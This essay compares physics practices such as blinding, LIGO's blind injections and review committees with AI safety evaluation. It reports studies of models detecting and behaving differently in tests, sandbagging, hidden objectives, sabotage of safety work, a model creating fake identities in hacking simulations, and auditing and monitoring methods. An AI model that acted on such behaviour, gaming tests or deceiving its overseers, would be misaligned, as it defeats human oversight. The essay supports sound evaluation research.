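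OpenAI also investigated a surprising result. In its tests, Astra was generally harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but on two of them it seemed slightly easier. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff attributed this mostly to errors in the monitoring and grading. They may well be right, and the correction did not make Astra look better. But a reader can't tell whether they looked as hard for errors in the results they expected.

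Many graders are AI models, which could be biased. Anthropic tested whether Claude models gave transcripts higher marks when told that Claude had written them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that an older model, Haiku 4.5, showed favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their marks by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This bias may be shrinking, but removing the model's name takes almost no effort anyway. People who grade their own lab's model may have stronger reasons to be lenient, since a bad result could delay its release.

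Some researchers already use parts of the physicists' approach. VentureBeat describes a benchmark called HUMAINE, in which people compare models without knowing which is which, though it measures what users like rather than safety. For each model, Li and colleagues used 20% of the transcripts to choose the wording of their questions, then checked that the wording still worked on other transcripts. This resembles how LIGO fixed its method on a subsample, but Li and colleagues weren't blind, because they chose the wording separately for each model.

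### Hiding the test from the model

Fair grading is of little use if a model behaved well only because it detected that it would be graded. Physicists don't face this problem with protons, but AI models are trained on text that includes a lot of writing about how researchers test them, which can prepare them for an evaluation.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families they studied.

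Those models were answering a direct question, but many models also consider whether they are being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the findings. Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned, partly because of these figures and partly because Apollo had only three days for the work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

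A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so some researchers look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary, reports that in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% of turns showed internal signs without the model mentioning a test, and in 0.8% the model mentioned a test without showing internal signs.

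The newest Claude models seem more aware of being evaluated than earlier ones. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites audits in which this awareness appeared to influence something the model did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

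Some tests rarely make models suspect they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned being in a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. That could change quickly, as Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

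The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring its behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a similar note in a test of whether a model's own values bias its answers, and the note reduced the bias in almost all the models.

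Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result when they studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in the middle of long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's purpose improved or worsened the results a lot, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

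Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes noticed real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the exercises overstate the danger. UK AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

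Running the same test more times doesn't solve this. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of tests, when the lab's limit for real use is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, its rate in real use is 25%, which is over the limit. They also prove that an average score over a mixture of test-like and realistic situations cannot reveal such a gap. On an equal mixture, a model that always misbehaves in one kind of situation and never in the other gets the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both, so testers need to measure each kind of situation separately.

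Evaluators can also try to make the test more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, stopped each before the last turn and let Astra continue, while another model simulated the tool responses. When a judge model compared the real and simulated versions of each task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were impossible to tell apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulations, compared with 0.76% for the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models.

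In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests removing details of evaluations from the text that models learn from, but admits that the case for this still relies heavily on intuition. Researchers can go further if they have access to a model's internals, though outside evaluators often don't. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

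None of these methods guarantees that the model won't notice. When a model reasons about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating the result much like one from a contaminated test, which seems sensible.

### A blind comparison, step by step

Hiding the models' names from the graders is much easier than hiding the test from the models. Suppose a lab wants to claim that its new model takes a serious unauthorised action, such as disabling a monitoring system, in fewer than 1% of a certain kind of office task. It has 1,000 such tasks and can also run its previous model on them. A blind comparison might go like this:

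1. An outside keyholder, perhaps a university or a safety institute, collects both models' transcripts for all the tasks. The keyholder removes the names and gives each of the 2,000 transcripts its own random code. Labelling the models X and Y would be riskier, because a grader who recognised one X transcript would then know them all.
2. The graders study the transcripts from 200 of the tasks. They use these to decide what counts as a serious unauthorised action, what to do about runs that crashed, and how to word the instructions for any automatic grader.
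3. They set the decision threshold. The lab can make its claim if the new model takes no more than three serious unauthorised actions in the other 800 tasks. Three would give an upper limit of about 0.97% at 95% confidence, and four would give about 1.14%.
4. The keyholder publishes the rule and the threshold. This is called registering the analysis in advance, and medical researchers do it for clinical trials.
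5. The graders grade the remaining 1,600 transcripts and send the grades to the keyholder. Nobody adds up the results for either model yet.
6. The keyholder reveals which model wrote each transcript, and the lab publishes the result, whatever it is.

This procedure prevents graders from being more lenient because a release depends on their decisions. If the new model had no clear violations but ten borderline ones, graders who didn't know which model they were reading might excuse five, and the remaining five would be too many for the lab to make its claim. If they knew that the release depended on the result, they might excuse seven, leaving three, which would be few enough. They could do this without being dishonest, since each excuse could seem reasonable by itself. The procedure also stops the lab from rewording the grading instructions or dropping awkward tasks after seeing the result.

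Transcripts from the previous model have to be included even if nobody is interested in it, because otherwise the graders would know that every transcript came from the new one. Klein and Roodman's doubts about blinding people who inspect events one by one apply less here, because graders can see whether a model misbehaved without knowing which model it was.

A model's style is the most likely thing to reveal its identity to a blinded grader. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether transcripts of real use looked like tests. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as least like tests, mainly because of how they were written rather than what the users had asked for. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores. Replacing as many as nine messages at the end of each transcript with the judge's own text did not remove the effect. A human grader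 who has used the models being compared might recognise them too. Length could also be a clue, since OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same setting.

The keyholder could have another model rewrite all the transcripts in one style, but this might remove the evasive phrases that graders need to see. The keyholder could instead show graders only what the models did. OpenAI found that this would catch many of the most destructive actions. However, a model that deliberately does poor work can look just like one that made an honest mistake, and its written reasoning may be the only way to tell them apart. It would probably be best to grade the actions first and then the reasoning, and to publish both sets of grades.

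The graders should also guess which model wrote each transcript, whatever the keyholder does. Random guesses would be right about half the time. If the graders are right 80% of the time, the blinding has mostly failed, and the lab should disclose this with the result.

Rare misbehaviour is harder to study this way. When OpenAI simulated coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. At that rate, the 200 tasks used for writing the rule would probably contain no examples, so the graders would have to learn from incidents involving other models. Claims about rarer behaviour also require many more tasks. The lab would need about 3,000 tasks without an incident to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

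Blind grading also can't make up for badly chosen tasks. If the tasks give a model no reason to misbehave, or the model can tell they are fake, the transcripts will be misleading however fairly the graders judge them.

### Can exploratory work fix its method in advance?

Safety researchers often don't know what they are looking for. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers, and a grading rule written beforehand might not have covered this. Graders who follow such a rule could also miss something obvious, as Richter did with the pion decay.

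But discoveries of this kind don't need blinding, since a single well-documented case counts even if the researcher hoped to find it. Blinding becomes useful when researchers want to measure how often something happens, compare that rate with the previous model's, or claim that it never happens. They can explore freely until they have a specific question, then answer it blind with new tasks.

The objection is stronger when a lab claims that a danger is absent, because the public also wants to know about dangers nobody has thought of, and a fixed rule covers only those its writers imagined. Graders should therefore be able to report anything strange they notice while they are still blind, even if it has nothing to do with the rule. If they find a new kind of misbehaviour, the lab can add it to the rule, have blind graders apply the new rule to every transcript from both models, and publish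 the results under both the old and new rules, which is roughly what LIGO did about the airplane.

Evaluations also change quickly. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026, and by September 22 it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. A lab can still commit to a method, because the method only has to stay the same for one comparison. The lab can use a better test next time, as long as it runs the old model on that test too.

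## What is learned by secretly planting a fake result?

LIGO and its European partner Virgo secretly added fake signals, called blind injections, to their own data. This tested whether the collaborations would recognise a real discovery and whether their members could agree to announce one, neither of which blinding shows.

### The first drill

The physicist Patrick Brady proposed the idea, and a set of slides from 2007, LIGO's *Blind Injection*, laid out the rules:

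- A small committee would choose the fake signals at random, within limits, and create them by moving the detectors' mirrors as a gravitational wave would.
- The number of signals would also be random, with a 37% chance of none, 37% of one and 18% of two.
- The detectors would record every injection, but members promised not to look at that record.
- LIGO's director would hold the details.
- Anyone who found a candidate had to take it to their search group, a detection committee and then the whole collaboration before asking the director whether it was fake.

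It was important that there might be no fake signal. If the physicists had known there was one, they could have assumed that any convincing signal was probably the fake one.

The committee planted two fake signals. One was a short burst around the autumn equinox of 2007, which became known as the Equinox Event. One search program detected it, but another that covered the same frequencies did not. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), noise would produce a similar event about once in 43 years. Because the physicists had run several searches, the chance that noise would produce at least one such event was about 10%. They neither confirmed the signal nor ruled it out.

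In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) describes watching LIGO physicists argue for 18 months about a planted signal. Some got very angry, and at the end nobody was sure whether the exercise had succeeded. It seems right not to announce a discovery that has a 10% chance of being noise, but LIGO would probably also have failed to announce a real wave of that strength.

The other fake signal imitated two very dense objects spiralling into each other. It arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Livingston detector, so a rule for excluding noisy periods removed it from the main list of candidates. The physicists had planned to check the excluded periods for strong signals, but they learned about the planted signal before they did so. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) argues that they would have recognised the signal as interesting. They may well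 have, but the drill ended too early to test this.

### The Big Dog

In 2009 the collaborations agreed to try again. About five people had the authority to plant signals, and they kept the secret even from much of the top management.

On 16 September 2010, software flagged a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. Nine people joined a conference call in the middle of the night and, after half an hour, had robotic telescopes look for its source. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog.

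They then had to work out how often noise alone could produce such a signal. A gravitational wave reaches the two LIGO sites within about a hundredth of a second of each other. The physicists shifted one site's data by several seconds relative to the other's, so any match had to be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise, which contained five coincidences at least as strong as the Big Dog. After allowing for the six categories of event searched, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) estimates that noise would produce such a signal once in 7,000 years.

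They also looked for other causes. The Livingston detector had recorded a loud glitch nine seconds before the end of the signal, so they removed the glitch and repeated the analysis, but the signal was still there. Seismometers, microphones and radio receivers recorded nothing that could explain the signal.

Writing the paper was also hard. *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, a Nautilus article by two physicists who took part, describes arguments over every word, including whether to call the result a discovery, a detection or only evidence. The collaboration settled on a title that began "Evidence for the Direct Detection".

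An independent committee checked the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 joining by video, and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They opened champagne. Then Jay Marx, LIGO's director, opened an envelope he had been carrying for six months and told them the Big Dog was a fake.

The analysts had found the signal but seemed to have got some details wrong. They thought it came from two black holes, but according to the envelope it represented a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, they discovered that the mistakes were in the fake signal. According to LIGO, the people who planted it had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they easily recovered the right answers.

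### What a software test would have missed

LIGO can test its analysis programs much more easily by adding simulated signals to recorded data than by moving the detector's mirrors. It can do this thousands of times to learn how often the programs find a signal of a given strength. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) explains that moving the mirrors also tests the detector itself.

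Neither test needs to be secret, and neither involves a person on a night shift deciding whether to wake the astronomers. The Big Dog tested the whole process, from the detector's mirrors to the vote on the paper. *LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"* (Katsavounidis, 2021) lists the questions it addressed, including whether more than 1,000 physicists could agree on a title.

A real signal arrived in September 2015. The physicists reused their checklist from 2010 and adapted the old committee system to review it. Two writers in Nautilus remember people being surprisingly calm, and give the drill much of the credit. They also say it had not been clear before 2011 that any amount of evidence would satisfy the whole collaboration. It seems plausible that the drill helped, though nobody can know how the discovery would have gone without it.

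### Why LIGO stopped

People worked hard on the Big Dog for six months while suspecting it might be fake. Katsavounidis says the drills delayed papers and that the possibility of a fake may make analysts less keen to search. Weinstein described the choice as staying up all night for a Nobel Prize or deciding the signal was probably a blind injection and getting some sleep. Collins, however, found that the physicists mostly managed to treat the Equinox Event as real.

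Even after the drills ended, many and perhaps all of the scientists who heard about the 2015 signal first assumed it was fake, according to LIGO's *DARM recon*. A member of the 2010 injection team told them that nobody had planted anything, but they still asked to see the secret record, which was empty. They then checked dozens of data channels in case a former colleague with a grudge had faked the signal.

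Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO made no blind injections in the first observing run of its upgraded detectors and had no plans to make any later. They don't give a reason, but the most likely one is that the injections were no longer needed. Their main purpose was to prepare for a first detection, which came four days before the run was officially due to start. More real signals soon followed, and these gave the physicists practice without wasting time on fake ones.

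### Hidden flaws in AI models

AI researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model to have it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems used to train models, and then to keep this aim secret. Four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

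People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI auditor that can play it repeatedly. The auditor found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools let the auditor search the model's training data and examine the model's internal activity.

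AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI auditor ten guesses for each model. The auditor was right 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another AI wrote many different openings for the model to continue. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer auditors would probably do better.

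Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so these figures don't show how often the auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests of their abilities. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A referee enforced the rules, and the teams first played a practice game to check that no secrets leaked between them.

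The auditors judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. When the referee later let them retrain the models as part of their investigation, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still misjudged three of the five.

Anthropic did better in a test that resembled its own pre-release checks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without trying to make them hide it, and added two harmless models. A researcher who does the same job in real audits worked with an automated auditor and correctly identified all five within two hours. The researcher's verdict on the saboteurs included "Would try hard to block broad deployment."

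On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear examples of sabotage by all three, and its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned them. But when it combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report, it left out the evidence against the other two, so an executive who read only that report would have missed them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

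All these exercises end when the auditors hand in their answers, so none has tested how an AI lab decides whether to believe a finding. LIGO's software found the planted Big Dog signal in about a minute, and the physicists spent the next six months deciding whether to believe it. The researcher in Anthropic's test would have tried hard to block a release, but nobody asked the company's management to cancel one.

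### A full drill for an AI lab

Suppose a lab wants to know whether it would stop the release of a model that sabotages safety research. LIGO planted its fake at the mirrors, where real signals enter. The lab should likewise plant an altered model at the start of its checks, because a fake report would skip most of the process. The drill might work like this:

1. The lab and a safety institute agree on a period of, say, six months in which drills may happen. They choose the number at random, and it can be zero. The staff know about the arrangement but not the number.
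2. Three to five people plant the flaw. They have no part in the audit or the release decision, and at least one works outside the lab, so that the lab can't plant only easy flaws. They retrain a copy of the model that the lab is planning to release. Someone else checks that the flaw works as described, since LIGO's planters got theirs wrong.
3. The institute holds the envelope, which contains a description of the flaw and a digital fingerprint of the altered model. There is an envelope for every release, even if it only says that nobody planted anything. The lab's chief executive shouldn't hold it, because someone who knows that an alarm is fake can afford to look responsible.
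4. The auditors test the altered copy with their usual tools and deadline, and send their report to the usual people.
5. The managers decide in writing whether to release the model, delay it or investigate further. They also draft any warnings to governments or customers.
6. The institute opens the envelope as soon as the managers have signed, whatever they decided. If the flaw was real, the decision takes effect and the warnings go out. If it was planted, the lab throws away the altered copy and audits the original.

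The lab would keep the altered copy away from customers and important computer systems throughout. It would also have to open the envelope before every release, because otherwise it might release the altered copy if its auditors had missed it.

If the auditors find a planted flaw, the lab still can't assume that everything else they found is part of the drill, because the copy may have inherited real flaws from the original. The lab can run the same tests on the original model, which LIGO couldn't do with its signal, and any problem that appears in both models is real.

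Staff should act on some alarms before a committee reviews them. If a model seems to be attacking outside computers, for example, they should disconnect it immediately and investigate afterward. The institute should have someone available at all hours who can open the envelope in an emergency. Opening it may spoil a drill, but that's much better than leaving a real attack running.

The possibility of a drill could do more harm at an AI lab than it did at LIGO. Most physicists hoped that the Big Dog signal was real, so suspecting it might be fake made them more careful. People with a product to launch would hope that an alarm was fake, and the possibility of a drill would give them an excuse to believe it. That's why the managers have to decide what to do before they learn whether the alarm is a drill, and the lab has failed if they do nothing because they think it probably is one.

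The institute should record which step failed. The auditors might miss the flaw, leave it out of their summary or be unable to convince the managers, and each problem needs a different remedy.

A drill would delay a release, since the lab would have to audit the original model afterwards. The lab could save time by giving the auditors both the original and the altered copy under code names and asking the managers to decide on each, but the auditors might identify the altered copy just by comparing the two. Katsavounidis recommends that a network of supernova detectors keep the drill period short and prefer a quick, satisfactory answer over a slow, perfect one, and this advice would also suit a lab.

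### How much a few drills can prove

If a lab finds eight of ten planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A lab that finds 44% of flaws on average has a 2.5% chance of finding eight or more out of ten, and a lab that finds 97% has about a 3% chance of finding eight or fewer.

Anthropic's auditor found three out of three saboteurs. By the same method, that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of flaws, a lab would have to find 29 out of 29 planted flaws. At four full drills a year, this would take more than seven years, and the lab would have replaced its models and probably its auditors by then.

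Automated auditors can run more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each of the 56 models, or 896 times for each set of tools. But those models had only 14 different behaviours, so the results are weaker evidence of whether the auditors would find an unfamiliar flaw than the number of runs suggests.

Labs could therefore follow LIGO and use many low-effort tests to estimate how often they find flaws, and a few full drills to test everything else. Even one drill can expose a broken step. In one of LIGO's drills, the physicists learned the answer before they had checked the periods they had excluded.

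### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

A high score on any of these tests would mean little if planted flaws were much easier to find than natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they may be. They planted each flaw with a short burst of narrow training, which tends to change a small part of the model in ways researchers can detect. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model.

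An auditor's success also depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. Averaged across all the tools, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from examples and been trained more effectively not to confess. A lab could therefore make its auditors look much better or worse, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing a different training method.

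Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. But they think such a model may be easier to retrain to show its full ability.

The best evidence on this comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, with 100 responses to each, and couldn't distinguish these models from harmless ones, so planted flaws aren't always easy to find.

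They had more success with a method based on how quickly a model learns. They trained each model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour but let only a small fraction of its parameters change. Models that already had the hidden behaviour picked it up more quickly than those that didn't.

The method also worked on natural flaws. The model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues let only 5% of the numbers change, Qwen3.6 learned to do this 64% as strongly as it did with no restriction. Under the same limit, it didn't learn at all to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, and an earlier search had found no sign of either behaviour in the model. This suggests that planted flaws can help researchers develop methods that find real ones. But auditors can only use this method for a behaviour they already suspect, because they need examples to train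 on, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

LIGO also faced the risk that its drills would not resemble a real detection. The Big Dog, a planted signal, was strong and of a kind that LIGO's software was designed to find, and LIGO warned at the time that the first real detection might look nothing like it. The first real signal also came from two objects spiralling together, so the practice was unusually relevant. Drills at AI labs may not resemble the real results as closely.

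A lab probably learns more from failing a drill than from passing one, since the planted flaw may have been easy to find. If the lab misses a fairly obvious planted flaw, it has good reason to worry about subtler natural ones. The planters could make the test more realistic by sometimes using an older model with a natural flaw that its developers noticed only after release, as long as the auditors haven't heard about the flaw.

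## What do independent teams and review committees catch in physics?

Blinding stops analysts from steering towards the answer they expect, but it can't reveal faults such as a loose cable. Collaborations look for those by having other members repeat the work or by appointing a committee to question it. LIGO and Virgo did both for their first gravitational-wave detection, which has held up. In 2011 the OPERA experiment also had several groups repeat parts of its work, and they seemed to confirm its mistaken finding that neutrinos travel faster than light.

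### The path of a CMS paper

An analysis at CMS begins in a working group on one subject, such as the Higgs boson or the top quark. Physicists present a proposal to the group's conveners, who decide whether it should go ahead. If it does, the topic and the names of the people working on it go into a database that every member can read, and others are welcome to join. CMS described the later stages in 2011, roughly as follows:

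1. The authors report regularly to the working group. When the conveners are satisfied with the progress, they schedule a pre-approval meeting, and the whole collaboration can see the analysis at least a week beforehand.
2. Two senior officials appoint a review committee, usually of three people. After the pre-approval meeting, this committee takes over responsibility for the analysis from the working group.
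3. The authors answer every question from the meeting and the committee, and change the analysis where necessary.
4. They freeze the documentation and announce an approval talk two weeks ahead. Members ask questions after the talk, and the committee recommends either approval or more work.
5. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on a draft, including the physics. This can happen at the same time as the approval.
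6. The committee, the authors and others go through the entire paper in a final reading. Once the publications committee accepts it, the paper goes to a journal.

The handover after pre-approval seems particularly useful. By then the working group has spent a long time on the analysis and may have stopped noticing its assumptions, while the committee is fairly new to it. Freezing the documentation also helps, because critics know they are reading the version they will be asked to approve.

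CMS says the discussions can get very heated. It is confident that no journal would reject a paper that gets through, and most are published without major changes. This suggests that the internal reviewers find nearly everything a journal referee would. It is much weaker evidence that they find mistakes a referee couldn't see, and CMS gives no figures for how many errors reviewers catch at each stage.

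### Rules for a first detection

LIGO and Virgo wanted to decide how they would judge a first detection before they had one. In *The Process for Claiming a First Detection*, they divide the work into five steps.

- Step 0 happens before the detectors start taking data. Review committees examine each pipeline, the complete chain of software and choices that turns raw data into a result. The search groups write checklists for testing a candidate, and even outlines of the papers they hope to publish. The collaborations also agree how a second, independent pipeline must confirm any detection.
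- Step 1 starts when a search group sees a hint of a signal. The group tells the leaders, reminds everyone involved to keep it confidential and puts its case in writing. Staff at the detectors record exactly what state they were in and what people were doing there at the time.
- In Step 2 the leaders decide whether to continue. If they do, they tell all the members and appoint two people to lead the writing of the paper, one from the search group and one who knows the instruments.
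- In Step 3 a Detection Committee plays devil's advocate. It can prompt further work, such as an audit of the hardware, a new calibration or a repeat of the analysis with different settings.
- In Step 4 the committee reports to the members, who discuss the case and decide. If they vote, the result must be "overwhelmingly positive". Only then do the leaders check whether the signal was a blind injection.

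The second pipeline protects against a bug in one program or an odd choice by one group, but not against a fault in the detector, since both pipelines use the same data. The other steps, which involve people who know the hardware, are supposed to catch detector faults.

### Several programs, one signal

These rules had their first real test on 14 September 2015, when the signal GW150914, named after its date, arrived during a test run. Some of the preparations for Step 0 were unfinished. A month later, according to LIGO and Virgo's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015), reviewers were still examining that summer's changes to the program that first detected the signal, and another program needed two or three more weeks of review.

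Having several programs mattered because without the two live burst searches, nobody would have received a live alert. The one that raised the alarm looks for any short burst that appears in both detectors, and the other also found the signal. Two other live programs compare the data with the signals that theory predicts for pairs of dense objects. Both missed this signal because they were searching only for pairs weighing up to 15 times as much as the Sun, and this pair weighed about 70 times as much.

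Two slower programs, PyCBC and GstLAL, then searched for heavier pairs and found the signal easily. They agreed on its best match among 249,077 predicted signals, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they used the same library of predictions and the same rules for excluding noisy data. Two of the burst programs provided more independent support by reconstructing the wave without the library. Their versions overlapped by 92% and 95% with what general relativity predicts for two merging black holes.

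Meanwhile, other members worked through a checklist of at least 92 items, some of which they had practised on earlier injections. They looked for airplanes, which had produced a false signal in a LIGO search in 2003, and found none. They found a bug in a program at Livingston that produced a small glitch every 20 seconds, but the nearest glitch was more than four seconds from the signal.

### The committee that had to argue

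The Detection Committee had 15 members, all from the two collaborations. The spokespersons asked them to be "somewhat adversarial" and to raise the questions that sceptical outsiders would ask. But their role was "purely evaluative", so they could not approve or block the paper.

In January 2016, four months after the signal, the detection committee unanimously concluded that the evidence was strong enough to claim a detection, though it had some reservations (Whitcomb, 2016, *Report of the Detection Committee*).

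The first concerned the software reviews. Some had only just finished, and in some cases the search groups didn't fully agree with the reviewers' results. The committee had no reason to doubt the programs, but it had not been able to evaluate the reviews independently. It relied instead on several searches having found the same signal.

PyCBC and GstLAL also gave very different estimates of the probability that noise had produced the signal. PyCBC estimated that noise would do so less than once in 200,000 years, or a chance of less than about 1 in 5 million over the 16 days of data. GstLAL estimated the chance at about 1 in 70 billion. The two figures are compatible because PyCBC's was only an upper limit, based on finding no noise as strong as the signal, while GstLAL used a model of the noise to extrapolate further. But nobody had fully reconciled the two methods, so the committee advised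 using the more conservative number and the pipelines the collaborations knew best. This seems sensible, particularly as the conservative number was already convincing enough.

The spokespersons had also asked whether somebody could have faked the signal. The committee considered several ways to do it:

- A forger could have replaced the data files. LIGO stores more than 30 versions of the signal from different points in the electronics, and the forger would have had to make all of them consistent.
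- Someone could have moved the mirrors through an unusual channel. Investigators found the signal in every channel where it should have been and in none where it shouldn't.
- Someone could have hidden a small device in the electronics, perhaps just an iPod nano and some clips. Staff opened equipment at Hanford and found nothing. They planned to do the same at Livingston, but only after the observing run.
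- A rogue program could have altered the data and then deleted itself. At the time, the computers did not keep the logs that would have shown whether unauthorised code was running.

The committee couldn't completely rule out the rogue program, but thought the idea "utterly implausible", partly because the technical problems were so difficult and partly because it would have required a conspiracy among trusted colleagues. The second reason is rather weak in an inquiry into whether colleagues had cheated. Another signal on 26 December, which also looked real, was better evidence because by then the logs were in place and staff had restarted the computers.

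The inquiry was also less independent than it could have been. Two members of the committee, Mike Landry and Brian O'Reilly, had written a report on the state of the two sites, which the committee cited as a summary of the evidence against tampering. Such a committee needs people who know the detectors, but it would have been better if no members had been assessing their own work.

Finally, the committee asked the collaborations to delay their vote by two to four days so that members would have time to read the upcoming ninth draft, which would include new material. The committee had seen only the eighth draft, so it didn't know whether the writers had fixed the unclear passages it had pointed out. As a committee, it had checked the companion papers only for consistency with the main paper, not for technical correctness.

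The committee found no error that threatened the detection, but the signal was real, so there may have been none to find. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the committee would have stopped a false claim. The committee did strongly support the result while telling its colleagues which parts it hadn't checked, and this is probably the easiest part of the process to copy.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

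Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that can pass through the Earth, and in theory they should travel very slightly slower than light. OPERA, a collaboration of about 160 physicists, built a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy to study how neutrinos change from one type to another on the 730-kilometre journey from CERN. The physicists realised that they could also time the journey.

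*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the physicists measured the neutrinos' speed. CERN made the neutrinos by firing 10.5-microsecond pulses of protons at a target. Nobody could tell which proton had produced which neutrino, so the physicists compared the shape of the proton pulses with the pattern of more than 15,000 neutrino arrivals and found the delay that matched them best.

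Surveyors measured the distance between the two sites to within 20 centimetres. GPS receivers and atomic clocks synchronised the sites. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated this equipment, and its German counterpart checked the link with portable equipment. The neutrinos still appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, with an uncertainty of roughly 10 nanoseconds.

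In early September 2011, OPERA's members argued about whether to announce the result. According to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), a majority eventually voted in favour. About ten senior members refused to sign the paper. They wanted further checks that could take several months, though they didn't think anyone was hiding a mistake. These checks included an independent repeat of the statistical analysis and timing the neutrinos with a different part of the detector, which would involve measuring the cables very precisely.

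OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, pointed out that nobody outside the collaboration had found anything wrong. But Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and hadn't signed the paper, said, "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

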